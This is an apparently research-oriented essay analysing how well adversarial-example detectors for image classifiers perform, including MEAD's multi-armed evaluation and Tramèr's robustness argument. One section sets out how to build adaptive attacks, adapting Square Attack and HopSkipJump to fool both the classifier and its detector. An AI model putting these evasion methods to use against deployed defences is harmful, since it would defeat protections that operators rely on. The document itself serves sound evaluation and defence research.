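In a space of m dimensions, the number of neighbours within distance r grows roughly as r<sup>m</sup>, so when m is large, most neighbours are almost as far away as the furthest one. Neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a LID of 1.7, while those at 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4 give 25.9. The idea is that natural pictures lie close to a surface of few dimensions and that an attack pushes a picture off it, which raises the LID. The LID detector repeats the calculation at several layers and passes the results to a trained classifier.

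Feature squeezing makes simplified copies of the picture, for example with fewer brightness levels or a slight blur, and runs the classifier on each. The suspicion score is the largest ℓ1 distance between the class probabilities for the picture and those for a copy. It ranges from 0, when the probabilities don't change, to 2, when all the probability moves from one class to another.

MagNet trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, on natural pictures only. The autoencoder should reconstruct similar pictures well, so a large reconstruction error may be a sign of an attack. MagNet can also compare the classifier's outputs for the picture and its reconstruction.

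NSS, KD-BU and LID need adversarial examples for training, and Granese and colleagues trained them on examples from a single attack. The test therefore mostly measures how well these three detect attacks that were not used in their training. The other two detectors, feature squeezing and MagNet, need no adversarial examples.

### Attacks and limits

The gradient attacks include PGD under three norms and, under ℓ∞, BIM and FGSM, which takes a single step along the gradient. Granese and colleagues ran each of these with four objectives, the quantities an attack is meant to increase. Increasing cross-entropy moves probability away from the true label. The Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Fisher-Rao distance measure how far the probabilities have moved from those of the original picture. Gini impurity is zero for a fully confident prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely,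 so maximising it tends to produce low-confidence errors. The test also includes DeepFool, which steps across a nearby decision boundary, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a small perturbation that causes an error.

On CIFAR-10, Square Attack had an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.125 (about 32/255), four times the usual limit. Neighbouring stripes in the perturbation can therefore differ by a quarter of the full brightness range, which a person would notice at once.

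HopSkipJump's setting of ε = 0.1 is harder to interpret because the attack minimises a distance and has no ε of its own. It appears in the ℓ2 group, but 0.1 can hardly have been a limit on ℓ2 distance on MNIST, where many of its perturbations must have been far larger. HopSkipJump fooled the classifier on 99% of the digits, while PGD fooled it on about 1% with any one objective at an ℓ2 limit of 0.125, and on at most 63% at a limit of 2.

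HopSkipJump succeeded on only 41% of CIFAR-10 pictures. That low rate needs an explanation, because the attack starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong. Either something limited how far the altered picture could be from the original, or the classifier went back to labelling many pictures correctly after the attack had finished.

MEAD limited the rotation-translation attack on CIFAR-10 to 30° of rotation and a translation of 8, which could mean 8 pixels or 8% of the image's width. Shifting a 32×32-pixel image by 8 pixels both horizontally and vertically leaves 44% of the frame empty. A shift of 8% is 2.6 pixels, close to the 3 pixels that Engstrom and colleagues allowed. The attack's low success rate on CIFAR-10, discussed below, fits the smaller shift better.

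### The multi-armed rule

Granese and colleagues group attacks that have the same norm and ε and run the whole group on every picture, whereas a conventional test runs only one attack. They discard altered pictures that fail to fool the classifier. The detector gets credit for the original picture only if it flags every altered version that remains.

Take the photograph of a ship and a group of four attacks, PGD with each of the four objectives. The suspicion scores are invented.

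| Objective | Label after the attack | Suspicion score | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | aeroplane | 81 | yes |
| Kullback-Leibler | aeroplane | 66 | yes |
| Gini impurity | ship | 22 | no, the attack failed |
| Fisher-Rao | truck | 47 | yes |

With a threshold of 60, the detector flags two of the three successful attacks. A conventional test would count both as detections, but under the multi-armed rule the ship picture counts as missed. The detector needs a threshold of 47 or lower to catch all three. In effect, a picture's score is the lowest score of any successful attack on it, and the AUROC compares these lowest scores with the scores of natural pictures.

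The rule heavily penalizes a detector that misses different pictures under different attacks. A detector that catches each of four attacks on 80% of pictures will catch all four on 80% if it always misses the same 20%, but on only 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%, if its misses are independent. LID seems closer to the independent case. Against PGD on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ1 limit of 40, its AUROC was between 83.8% and 93.3% for each objective separately, and 54.9% for all four together. NSS fell much less on the same attacks, from at least 80.1% to 76.1%.

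Adding attacks can also raise the score, even though the rule takes a minimum. Against the same four attacks, feature squeezing had an AUROC of 71.4% with the Gini impurity objective alone and 74.6% with all four objectives. Attacks with Gini impurity often fool the classifier on fewer pictures. On MNIST at this limit, they succeeded on 54% of digits, compared with 85% for cross-entropy. The other objectives add pictures on which the Gini attack failed, and feature squeezing detects many of those easily. Granese and colleagues discard failed attacks, so two scores for one detector may be based on different sets of pictures.

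### Chance is no longer 50%

The multi-armed rule also lowers the score a useless detector would get. Suppose a detector assigns suspicion scores at random and k attacks on a picture succeed. The picture ranks above a natural one only if the natural picture has the lowest of the k + 1 scores, which happens with probability 1/(k + 1). This is the usual 50% with one attack, 20% with four, and 7.7% with twelve.

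Real detectors give similar scores to similar altered versions of a picture, so the chance level for a real group is between 1/(k + 1) and 50%. The chance level also depends on how many attacks succeed. On MNIST, an average of 0.14 out of 12 attacks fooled the classifier at an ℓ∞ limit ε of 0.03125 (about 8/255), and 8.85 did at a limit of 0.5. A detector's score can therefore fall as ε grows just because it has more successful attacks to catch.

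KD-BU is a poor detector, but Granese and colleagues' description of it as worse than a random detector in most settings is too harsh if 50% is the yardstick. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 36.8% in the ℓ∞ groups, which may be above chance for a dozen attacks, and reached 67.1% against DeepFool alone. Even so, it would have to flag 94% of natural pictures to catch 95% of the DeepFool ones.

### Results for rotations and shifts

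The rotation-translation attack is the only attack in its group, so its scores are ordinary AUROCs, where chance is 50%. The table lists them and the FPR at 95% TPR as percentages.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, FPR | MNIST, AUROC | MNIST, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 88.5 | 38.8 | 87.1 | 57.8 |
| LID | 88.0 | 58.1 | 98.1 | 8.2 |
| MagNet | 79.9 | 45.7 | 86.9 | 74.3 |
| KD-BU | 65.4 | 94.2 | 76.0 | 88.2 |
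| Feature squeezing | 62.7 | 82.5 | 61.5 | 85.9 |

The AUROCs of NSS and LID on CIFAR-10 differ by only half a point, but LID would wrongly flag 19 more natural images in every hundred. MagNet has a lower AUROC than LID but also a lower false-positive rate. Only LID on MNIST comes close to a usable false-positive rate.

The order is very different for attacks that add a perturbation. Here are the average multi-armed AUROCs for each attack type, with CIFAR-10 first and MNIST second.

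| Detector | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Rotation-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 62.9 / 96.8 | 64.0 / 90.3 | 71.9 / 88.7 | 88.5 / 87.1 |
| LID | 50.8 / 79.9 | 63.5 / 85.6 | 53.8 / 77.9 | 88.0 / 98.1 |
| MagNet | 49.6 / 98.1 | 50.9 / 90.0 | 78.0 / 98.5 | 79.9 / 86.9 |
| KD-BU | 50.9 / 45.6 | 59.0 / 50.3 | 36.8 / 34.1 | 65.4 / 76.0 |
| Feature squeezing | 75.4 / 79.8 | 74.9 / 73.5 | 52.7 / 76.4 | 62.7 / 61.5 |

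On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing is the best detector against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and the worst against rotation and translation. This is probably because blurring an image or reducing its number of brightness levels can remove a small perturbation, which changes the classifier's prediction and raises the suspicion score. Blurring doesn't undo a 20° rotation, so the classifier tends to make the same mistake and the score stays low.

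Granese and colleagues call NSS "by far, the best performing method" under their rule. On CIFAR-10, NSS averages 71.8% over the four columns, compared with 66.4% for feature squeezing. But this lead depends on the rotation-translation column. Without it, feature squeezing is slightly ahead, at 67.7% to 66.3%.

The ℓ∞ averages give equal weight to limits from 0.03125 to 0.5, although at 0.5 an attacker could turn every picture into the same uniform grey. AUROCs of 97.0% and 98.0% at limits of 0.25 and 0.5 raise MagNet's average to 78.0%. At 0.03125, where a person might not notice the change, MagNet scored 58.6% and NSS 83.0%. The praise for NSS is therefore better justified for attacks of a realistic size than the averages suggest.

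No detector does well everywhere, which is a reason to combine them. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks*, a talk announcement from the French computer science institute IRISA, describes a follow-up that combines detectors without retraining them. The stated reason for combining them is that single detectors tend to do poorly on types of attack absent from their training. Flagging every picture that any detector flags would be a crude way to combine them, since two detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of natural pictures can together wrongly flag up to 10%.

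### A fairer comparison between attacks

The rotation-translation score reflects one attack, while each ℓ∞ score on CIFAR-10 requires the detector to catch every successful attack among 12 or 13. If a detector caught each of 12 attacks on 90% of pictures and its misses were independent, it would catch all 12 on only 28% of pictures. The averages therefore don't show that rotations are easier to detect than ℓ∞ perturbations.

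Three other attacks in the test also stand alone, so their AUROCs are free of this effect. These are the figures for CIFAR-10.

| Detector | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | HopSkipJump | Rotation-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 57.0 | 56.4 | 66.1 | 88.5 |
| LID | 70.9 | 61.6 | 72.2 | 88.0 |
| MagNet | 51.1 | 50.5 | 52.2 | 79.9 |
| KD-BU | 67.1 | 53.0 | 67.3 | 65.4 |
| Feature squeezing | 66.0 | 86.7 | 75.7 | 62.7 |

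The rotation-translation attack is the easiest of the four for NSS, LID and MagNet to detect, by more than 15 points, but the hardest for feature squeezing.

These scores still leave out how often each attack fools the classifier. Suppose one attack fools it on 24% of pictures and the detector misses half of those, so 12% of all pictures get through. If another attack fools the classifier on 97% of pictures and the detector misses only 15% of those, almost 15% get through, even though the detector's score is much better against the second attack.

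MagNet's ℓ2 score of 90.0% on MNIST is an average that weights every attack equally, however rarely it succeeds, so a nearly harmless attack lowers the average. PGD at an ℓ2 limit of 0.125 fooled the classifier on about 1% of digits, and MagNet scored 64.3% against it. DeepFool fooled the classifier on 97% of digits, and MagNet scored 99.4%.

### HopSkipJump

| Detector | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, FPR | MNIST, AUROC | MNIST, FPR |
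|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 75.7 | 69.0 | 93.4 | 36.6 |
| LID | 72.2 | 83.6 | 89.3 | 41.0 |
| KD-BU | 67.3 | 94.0 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| NSS | 66.1 | 87.0 | 98.3 | 3.1 |
| MagNet | 52.2 | 93.8 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

MagNet separates MNIST digits perturbed by HopSkipJump from natural ones almost perfectly, but does little better than guessing on CIFAR-10. MNIST is easier because its digits are plain white strokes on black, which an autoencoder can reproduce closely. The size of the perturbations probably matters too. MagNet's AUROC against PGD on MNIST rose from 64.3% at an ℓ2 limit of 0.125 to 90.8% at 0.5 and 99.9% at 2. If HopSkipJump's perturbations were as large as its success rate suggests, an AUROC of 99.9% is to be expected and is little evidence that MagNet would detect smaller ones.

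Feature squeezing has the best score against HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10. One might expect this, because the attack produces images on the decision boundary, where a slight blur can restore the right label. But to catch 95% of these images, the detector would have to flag 69% of natural images too. The way it computes a score for each image may explain this high false-positive rate.

HopSkipJump might leave the ship image with probabilities of 0.45 for ship, 0.45 for aeroplane (very slightly higher) and 0.10 for the rest, while the blurred copy gets 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10. The ℓ1 distance is then 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80. PGD might leave the same image at 0.01 for ship and 0.99 for aeroplane. If the blurred copy gets the same probabilities as before, the distance is 0.84 + 0.94 + 0.10 = 1.88. Blurring corrects the label in both cases, but the HopSkipJump image gets less than half the suspicion score of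 the PGD image, and a natural picture full of fine detail could easily reach 0.80 too.

Other results fit this account. Against PGD with an ℓ1 limit of 40, feature squeezing scored 99.0% when the attack used cross-entropy and 71.4% when it used Gini impurity, which favours low-confidence errors. It scored 66.0% against DeepFool, which also stops near the decision boundary. Its 86.7% against the Carlini-Wagner attack fits less well, because that attack also looks for small perturbations.

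### Square Attack and an AUROC of 9.4%

Granese and colleagues scored Square Attack only in a group with the 12 gradient attacks at the same ε. Comparing this group with the nearest groups at smaller and larger ε that contain only those 12 attacks gives some idea of what Square Attack adds. The table shows multi-armed AUROCs on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | ε = 0.0625, gradient attacks | ε = 0.125, with Square Attack | ε = 0.25, gradient attacks |
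|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 96.0 | 9.4 | 97.3 |
| LID | 58.4 | 56.7 | 58.0 |
| MagNet | 74.6 | 87.0 | 97.0 |
| KD-BU | 35.2 | 34.9 | 45.1 |
| Feature squeezing | 53.7 | 46.5 | 49.4 |

The NSS figure of 9.4% therefore belongs to the group with Square Attack, and nothing about the gradient attacks on either side of it suggests such a low score. For each of the four objectives, Granese and colleagues also scored a smaller group made up of PGD, FGSM and BIM with that objective, plus Square Attack, which uses none of the four. NSS scored exactly 9.4% in every one. Since changing the gradient attacks' objective made no difference, Square Attack must be producing the lowest suspicion score on nearly every picture.

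An AUROC of 9.4% means that in about 91 of 100 random pairs, NSS gives the natural picture a higher suspicion score than the attacked one. A detector that guesses at random could score this low if 10 independent attacks per picture succeeded, but the smaller groups contain only four attacks, for which the lowest score expected by chance is 20%. NSS therefore responds to a real difference between natural and attacked pictures but ranks them in the wrong order. With its decisions reversed, it would detect Square Attack but miss the gradient attacks.

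The training is probably the cause. NSS learned from one attack how tampering changes local contrast, and stripes and squares change it differently. Granese and colleagues offer a similar explanation for MNIST, where NSS dropped to 73.9% at ε = 0.3125 from about 92% in the groups on either side. That group included both Square Attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which they point out work differently from PGD and its relatives. The MNIST drop can't be attributed to Square Attack alone, since the Carlini-Wagner attack lowered NSS to 63.2% on CIFAR-10 without Square Attack.

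Without a separate result for Square Attack, its effect on the other four detectors is hard to judge from the group scores. MagNet's 87.0% lies between the neighbouring scores, so Square Attack seems to have done it little harm. Feature squeezing's score dips slightly. LID and KD-BU already miss so many gradient attacks that a thirteenth attack could evade them on many pictures without changing the score much.

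### Why did so few rotations succeed?

In the MEAD evaluation, the rotation-translation attack fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on only 24% of pictures. In the original study, grid search fooled the standard classifier on about 97% of the pictures it had labelled correctly, and a single random transformation fooled it on about a third. MEAD's low rate needs explaining, because a search should fool a classifier more often than a single random transformation does.

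One possible cause is software that chooses a single rotation and shift for a whole batch of pictures. The classifier may misclassify a ship rotated by 12° and a frog rotated by −22°, with no single angle that fools it on both. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the most harmful transformation for a batch should still cause at least as many errors as a random one from the same range. Either the search covered few or mild transformations, or the classifier was more robust than the one from 2017.

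On MNIST, the attack succeeded on 85% of digits, compared with about 74% in the original study. The software therefore can't be weak in general, unless the limits for MNIST were wider.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that public libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has validated against the original code, and that some of these have bugs or have become weaker without anyone noticing. A tester can check for this by altering a classifier so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example, because an attack that then fails to find them is faulty.

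The 24% presumably include many pictures that the classifier gets wrong at a wide range of angles. A full search would add pictures that it gets wrong at only one or two angles, and the present scores don't show whether the detectors would catch those too.

### The missing control

The natural pictures in the test were upright, so a detector could score well merely by recognising resampling, from the traces that interpolation leaves in a rotated picture. To check for this, a tester can apply the angle and shift of each successful attack to other photographs, with the same interpolation and filling, and keep those that the classifier still labels correctly. The detector then scores the upright pictures, these harmlessly rotated ones and the successful attacks, and the tester compares the three sets in pairs. The table gives invented AUROCs for two idealised detectors.

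| Comparison | Detector of resampling | Detector of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial rotations against upright pictures | 88 | 88 |
| Harmless rotations against upright pictures | 88 | 50 |
| Adversarial against harmless rotations | 50 | 88 |

The usual test consists of the first row alone, where the two detectors look identical.

Matching the angles isn't quite enough, because photographs that are still classified correctly after a rotation may differ in content from those that aren't, for example by showing larger objects or plainer backgrounds. The tester can therefore also rotate the attacked photograph to a nearby angle at which the classifier labels it correctly. Such an angle should usually be easy to find, since about two thirds of random transformations did not fool the standard CIFAR-10 classifier that Engstrom and colleagues tested.

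Suppose the classifier mislabels a ship rotated by 12° but labels it correctly at 14°. The two copies have almost the same blur, corners and local contrast, which are all that NSS measures, so NSS should do little better than 50% on such pairs. Most of its 88.5% on CIFAR-10 would then come from recognising resampled pictures. The same applies to MagNet when it uses only the reconstruction error.

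KD-BU, LID and feature squeezing use the classifier's calculations, so they could in principle tell the two copies apart. Yet KD-BU and feature squeezing have the two lowest scores against rotations on both datasets, while NSS and MagNet, which can work from pixels alone, score well above them. This is the order one would expect if detection depended mostly on the traces of resampling. LID is the exception, with 88.0% on CIFAR-10 and 98.1% on MNIST, and the control would be most informative for it.

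## When the attacker takes the detector into account

Every attack in MEAD aimed only at the classifier, so it was a matter of luck whether the detector flagged the result. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence, and here its goal is to fool the classifier without setting off the detector. Write s(x̂) for the suspicion score of the altered picture and τ for the threshold at which the detector flags it. The attack succeeds if

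arg max<sub>k</sub> f<sub>k</sub>(x̂) ≠ y, s(x̂) < τ, and x̂ stays within the attack's limits.

AUROC doesn't suit this kind of test. An attacker who knows τ can stop as soon as the suspicion score drops below it, so the resulting pictures test the detector only at that threshold. It is better to set τ on natural pictures, for example so that the detector flags 5% of them, and then report the robust accuracy of the classifier and detector together.

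### What each attack then searches for

Square Attack needs a loss that is negative only when both conditions hold. One such loss is

max(L(x̂), c · (s(x̂) − τ)),

where L is the margin loss and c is a positive constant that puts the two terms on a similar scale. Suppose the margin is −0.30, the suspicion score is 66, the threshold is 60 and c is 0.01. The classifier is already wrong, but the combined loss is 0.06 because the detector still flags the picture. An update that raises the margin to −0.10 and lowers the suspicion score to 58 brings the loss to −0.02, and the attack has succeeded. Adding the two terms would be a mistake. Before the update, the sum is −0.30 + 0.06 = −0.24, which looks like success although the detector flags the picture.

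This requires access to the suspicion score. If the system reports only whether it flagged the picture, Square Attack gets no guidance while the picture remains flagged. HopSkipJump suits this case better because it needs only a yes-or-no answer. The attacker redefines φ(x̂) as 1 if the label is wrong and the detector doesn't flag the picture, and as −1 otherwise. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, though the attacker may need a different starting picture. A detector may well flag a mixture of the original and random noise, but it should accept most natural photographs of another class.

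The new φ also removes an artefact of the ordinary test. HopSkipJump normally stops where the top two classes are almost tied, so a detector that flags low confidence easily catches its pictures. With the combined answer, the attack stops at a picture that the detector accepts.

For rotations and shifts, the attacker searches the same 775-point grid and needs only one point where the classifier errs and the detector doesn't flag the picture. Engstrom and colleagues found that a significant minority of pictures are misclassified at 20% or more of the grid points, which is at least 155 points. If a detector caught 90% of these points and its misses were independent, it would catch all 155 for about one picture in 12 million. Misses at neighbouring angles are surely not independent, so the detector's real odds are better, but a test with one misclassified rotation per picture is much easier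 to pass.

The multi-armed rule in MEAD applies the same filter to a short list of finished attacks. An adaptive attack can also search for images that those attacks did not produce.

### A detector that passes the ordinary tests

Another example uses a "picture" made of two numbers. The original is a ship at (0, 0), and the attacker may change each number by up to 2. The classifier labels a picture "aeroplane" whenever the first number is above 1. In natural aeroplanes, the second number is close to 1 or −1, so the detector flags any picture labelled "aeroplane" if the absolute value of its second number is below 0.5 or above 1.5.

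| Ordinary attack | Where it ends | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack starting at the original | (2, 0) | yes |
| HopSkipJump | just past (1, 0) | yes |
| Square Attack | (2, 2) or (2, −2) | yes |

The detector catches every attack tested, even under the multi-armed rule. But it accepts the point (1.2, 1), which is within the attacker's limits and which the classifier misclassifies as an aeroplane. In total, the detector accepts half of the region in which the attacker can make the classifier err.

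Square Attack fails here even with the combined loss, because it tries only the corners of the allowed region and the detector flags both corners where the classifier errs. If the tester lowers ε from 2 to 1.2, the attack reaches (1.2, 1.2), which passes the detector. There is little reason to use less than the largest allowed ε when there is no detector, but a detector may be less likely to flag a smaller change, so a tester should run Square Attack at several values of ε up to the limit.

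HopSkipJump with the combined answer can start from a natural aeroplane at (3, 1). Its first binary search stops at (1.5, 0.5), which is already within the limits. With perfect direction estimates, the first five boundary points are 1.58, 1.32, 1.23, 1.47 and 1.18 away from the original. The nearest successful point is (1, 0.5), which is 1.12 away. This point is at a corner where the classifier's boundary meets the detector's, and each jump away from one boundary can make the attack land further along the other. The convergence theorem for HopSkipJump assumes a smooth boundary, so it doesn't cover such corners. A tester should therefore allow more queries than for the classifier alone and keep the closest picture found in any round.

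In *MEAD*, Granese and colleagues trained detectors on a two-dimensional problem with two overlapping clouds of points. A detector trained on attacks that maximise cross-entropy had an accuracy of 71% on natural and attacked points, which dropped to 62% when the attacks maximised Gini impurity instead. Another detector, trained on Gini impurity attacks, dropped from 87% to 63% when tested on cross-entropy attacks. The cross-entropy attacks pushed points deep into the wrong region, while the Gini impurity attacks left them where the classifier was least certain, so neither detector was trained on the kind of point the other attack produced. The attackers lowered accuracy by changing their objective, without knowing anything about the detectors.

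### Would an "unknown" label stop HopSkipJump?

Chen and colleagues suggest that adding an "unknown" class for low-confidence inputs could hinder attacks like theirs by widening the decision boundary. Whether this works depends on the attacker's goal.

An attacker who only wants the picture to stop being labelled "ship" can count "unknown" as a success. The attack then runs as before but needs to change the picture less, because "unknown" lies between "ship" and "aeroplane". This could matter for a service that has to process every picture, but Tramèr's definition of robust accuracy counts rejecting an altered picture as safe.

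An attacker who wants a wrong label has to treat "unknown" as a failure. The direction estimate still works because there is a sharp boundary between "unknown" and "aeroplane", but this boundary is further from the original. Suppose S, the lead of the best wrong label over the right one, rises steadily with distance, from −0.52 at the original to 0 at a distance of 0.5. If the model answers "unknown" unless the top label leads by at least 0.2, the boundary moves to a distance of 0.69. The attack then needs a 38% larger change, which may exceed the limit.

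So the label gives real protection if the model doesn't confidently misclassify any picture within ε of the original. An undefended classifier is unlikely to meet this condition, because neural networks often make confident mistakes close to natural pictures. The label can also defeat HopSkipJump simply because the attack usually starts from a noisy picture. If the model labels all the noisy pictures "unknown", the software may report that it found no starting point. Starting from a photograph of another class solves that problem, and a tester who doesn't try this will overestimate the defence.

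Hiding the detector's verdict hinders an attacker more than adding a label does. Suppose a service returns "aeroplane" for every such picture and sends the flagged ones to a human reviewer without telling the attacker. The attacker can't compute the combined φ without the detector's verdict, and can only attack a copy of the detector and hope that the result also fools the original.

### Ten detectors in 2017

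Carlini and Wagner tested attacks with and without access to the real detector. Their attack used gradients to search for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces one chosen wrong label. They ran it first against the classifier alone. If the detector did well enough to justify a further test, they then ran it against the classifier and detector together.

The table lists the ten detectors by their design. Several use principal components, the directions in which a set of pictures varies most. The last column gives the average ℓ2 change the attack needed, first without the detector and then with it.

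| What the detector uses | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker targets it |
|---|---|---|
| An extra class for adversarial pictures | catches 98.5% on MNIST | 2.05 to 2.26, MNIST |
| A second network on the picture | catches 98% on MNIST | 2.05 to 2.31, MNIST |
| A second network on hidden layers | catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 to 0.227, CIFAR-10 |
| Principal components of the picture | works on MNIST, finds no difference on CIFAR-10 | evaded |
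| A classifier limited to a few principal components | – | easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of hidden layers | first stage catches 56% on CIFAR-10, with 40% false alarms | – |
| A statistical test on whole sets of pictures | finds no difference, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | – |
| Kernel density | works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | 2.05 to 3.81, MNIST |
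| Uncertainty under random switching-off of units | catches 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 2.05 to 3.68, MNIST |
| A 3×3 blur | undoes 80% of the attacks | no increase |

The detector that randomly switches off units (dropout) was the hardest to evade. On CIFAR-10, it forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger, although people still could not see them. KD-BU, one of the weaker detectors in MEAD, combines this method with kernel density. Carlini and Wagner found that 80% of adversarial pictures on CIFAR-10 had a higher density than the originals, so the density half of KD-BU rates most of them as more normal than the originals.

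The principal-component detector worked on MNIST because of a trivial difference at the edge of the picture, which is nearly always pure black in MNIST but was slightly brighter in adversarial digits. Square Attack's stripes also cover the edge, so this detector would probably catch it every time. An attacker who left the edge unchanged would remove this difference. Small rotations with black filling should mostly keep the edge black, so the detector might catch every Square Attack image and few rotated ones without detecting misclassification itself.

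The random detector still caught 60% of the pictures from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They traced the failure to their loss, which varied too widely in size for the search to balance it against the size of the change to the picture. With a better loss, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly robust detector. This is a good reason to ask how hard the testers tried to make an adaptive attack work, especially when they also designed the detector.

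Access to the detector mattered little. When the attacker had only a copy trained on other data, the attack on the extra-class detector succeeded on 98% of MNIST digits, the same share as without a detector, and the average change grew from 5.1 to 5.3. Against the random detector, 90% of the digits made for the copy also fooled the original, and making the changes 15% larger raised this to 98%. A service therefore can't rely on hiding its detector's output if attackers can train a similar detector.

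The study shows that undetected adversarial examples exist close to natural images, but not that Square Attack or HopSkipJump would find them within a realistic number of queries. Neither attack existed yet, and the study used only gradient-based attacks.

### Why robust detection is suspicious in general

Carlini and Wagner had to design attacks for the detectors they broke, but Tramèr's theorem gives reason to doubt a detector's robustness before anyone designs an attack. The theorem shows that a detector that is robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is just as robust at ε/2. The proof requires the distance to satisfy the triangle inequality, so that two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The detector must also accept and correctly label the original picture, and the classifier must be allowed to search every picture within ε/2, however long that takes.

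The last premise is the easiest to dispute. The classifier would need longer than the age of the universe to classify one picture, so perhaps it isn't surprising if it is more robust than a practical one. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use more computing time to make a classifier more robust. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training pictures, so a shortage of computation doesn't seem to be the problem. Theory and experiments suggest that the problem is a shortage of data, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. He admits that this evidence is not a proof.

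The theorem also has a converse, which is that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects a picture if the classifier gives a different label to any picture within ε/2 of it. The drawback is that it also rejects natural pictures near the decision boundary. The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

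Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness for each picture, fit this well. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier at 4/255 had a robust accuracy of 39%, and a certified detector at 8/255 had 37%. At double these distances, the figures were 33% and 32%. In this comparison, the option to reject pictures only about doubled the distance at which the defences reached similar robust accuracy.

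Tramèr checked the papers behind three of the five detectors in MEAD. For each paper, he estimated the implied robust accuracy by subtracting the false-positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%.

| Detector | Data and ℓ2 limit | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
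| KD-BU | CIFAR-10, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

Tramèr reads these papers' results as estimates of the worst case. One can object that most of the papers measured detection of particular attacks and proved nothing about the rest. But in that case they haven't shown robustness, and a reader who takes a high detection rate as a sign of security is also assuming that it holds for attacks the papers didn't test.

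A detector's results can still be suspect after it has been tested with an adaptive attack. One detector from 2021 was tested this way, and its results on CIFAR-10 implied a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an ℓ2 limit of 4, while the best classifier reached only 10% at a limit of 2. On MNIST, the same paper used a limit larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. Within that limit, an attacker can often replace the digit with a different one, which no detector could reasonably flag, so the adaptive attack must have been weak.

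### Does the argument carry over to rotations?

Tramèr points out that his proof fails for adversarial patches, which change one connected area of a picture. A patch is usually measured by its area, which doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, a single patch that contains two tiny patches in opposite corners must cover almost the whole picture.

Ideal rotations are simpler, because a turn of at most 15° followed by another of at most 15° is never more than 30°. A detector that is robust up to 30° should therefore yield a classifier that is robust up to 15°. Given a picture tilted by up to 15°, the classifier turns it through every angle up to 15° in both directions and returns the label of the first version the detector accepts. The upright original is among these versions, and all of them are within 30° of it.

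For rotations, this search has one dimension, the angle, instead of 3,072, so checking a fine grid of angles would take seconds. The classifier in Tramèr's argument would therefore be practical. Researchers who claim robust detection of rotations could build it and measure its accuracy instead of relying on what seems plausible.

If the limits apply separately to horizontal and vertical shifts, two shifts of 1.5 pixels along both axes, with a 15° rotation between them, can add up to 3.34 pixels along one axis, more than the expected 3. Limiting the straight-line length of each shift avoids this.

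Real software causes a more serious problem, because rotating a digital picture blurs it and cuts off the corners, and rotating it back blurs it again without restoring the corners. The original is then no longer among the versions that the classifier tries. Suppose a detector flags every resampled picture and accepts every untouched one. It would score perfectly on a test with upright natural pictures, but the classifier built from it would never find a version the detector accepts and would have to guess. Tramèr's theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt a high score against rotations, since a detector can legitimately achieve one by recognising resampling. Any reason for doubt would have to come from a control with harmless rotations.

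The argument does hold exactly for the whole-pixel shifts that Michaeli and Soudry used. Pixels pushed off one side reappear on the other, so shifting back restores the original image. A detector robust to shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction would yield a classifier robust to shifts of up to 3, and the search would take at most 7 × 7 = 49 runs of the detector.

### A combination of four detectors

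No single detector did well in all of MEAD. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, combined several detectors without retraining them. They used four small networks that take only the classifier's ten raw scores as input. Each was trained to detect PGD attacks with one of MEAD's four objectives, and on its own each was much weaker than NSS.

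Let q<sub>k</sub> be the probability that detector k gives to "adversarial". For each picture, the method chooses the combined probability q that solves

min<sub>q</sub> max<sub>k</sub> D(q<sub>k</sub> ‖ q),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, used here as the penalty for reporting q if detector k was the one to trust. The solution is a weighted average of the detectors, with new weights for every picture. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the largest penalty always comes from the most or the least suspicious detector, and the other two have no influence.

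If one detector reports 0.99 and the other three report 0.02, the plain average is 0.26 and the minimax answer is 0.51. One high score therefore counts for about half of the result, however many other detectors report low scores. This suits cases where each detector detects one kind of attack.

The table compares the combination with NSS, giving the AUROC followed by the FPR at 95% TPR. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. Square Attack had an ℓ∞ limit of 0.125, and the other attacks had the same settings as in MEAD.

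| Attack | CIFAR-10, combination | CIFAR-10, NSS | SVHN, combination | SVHN, NSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 86.1, 49.1 | 66.1, 87.0 | 96.0, 10.2 | 67.6, 84.2 |
| Rotation-translation | 82.7, 52.4 | 88.5, 38.8 | 90.2, 23.2 | 91.2, 0.2 |
| Square Attack alone | 91.2, 39.6 | 9.4, 99.9 | – | – |
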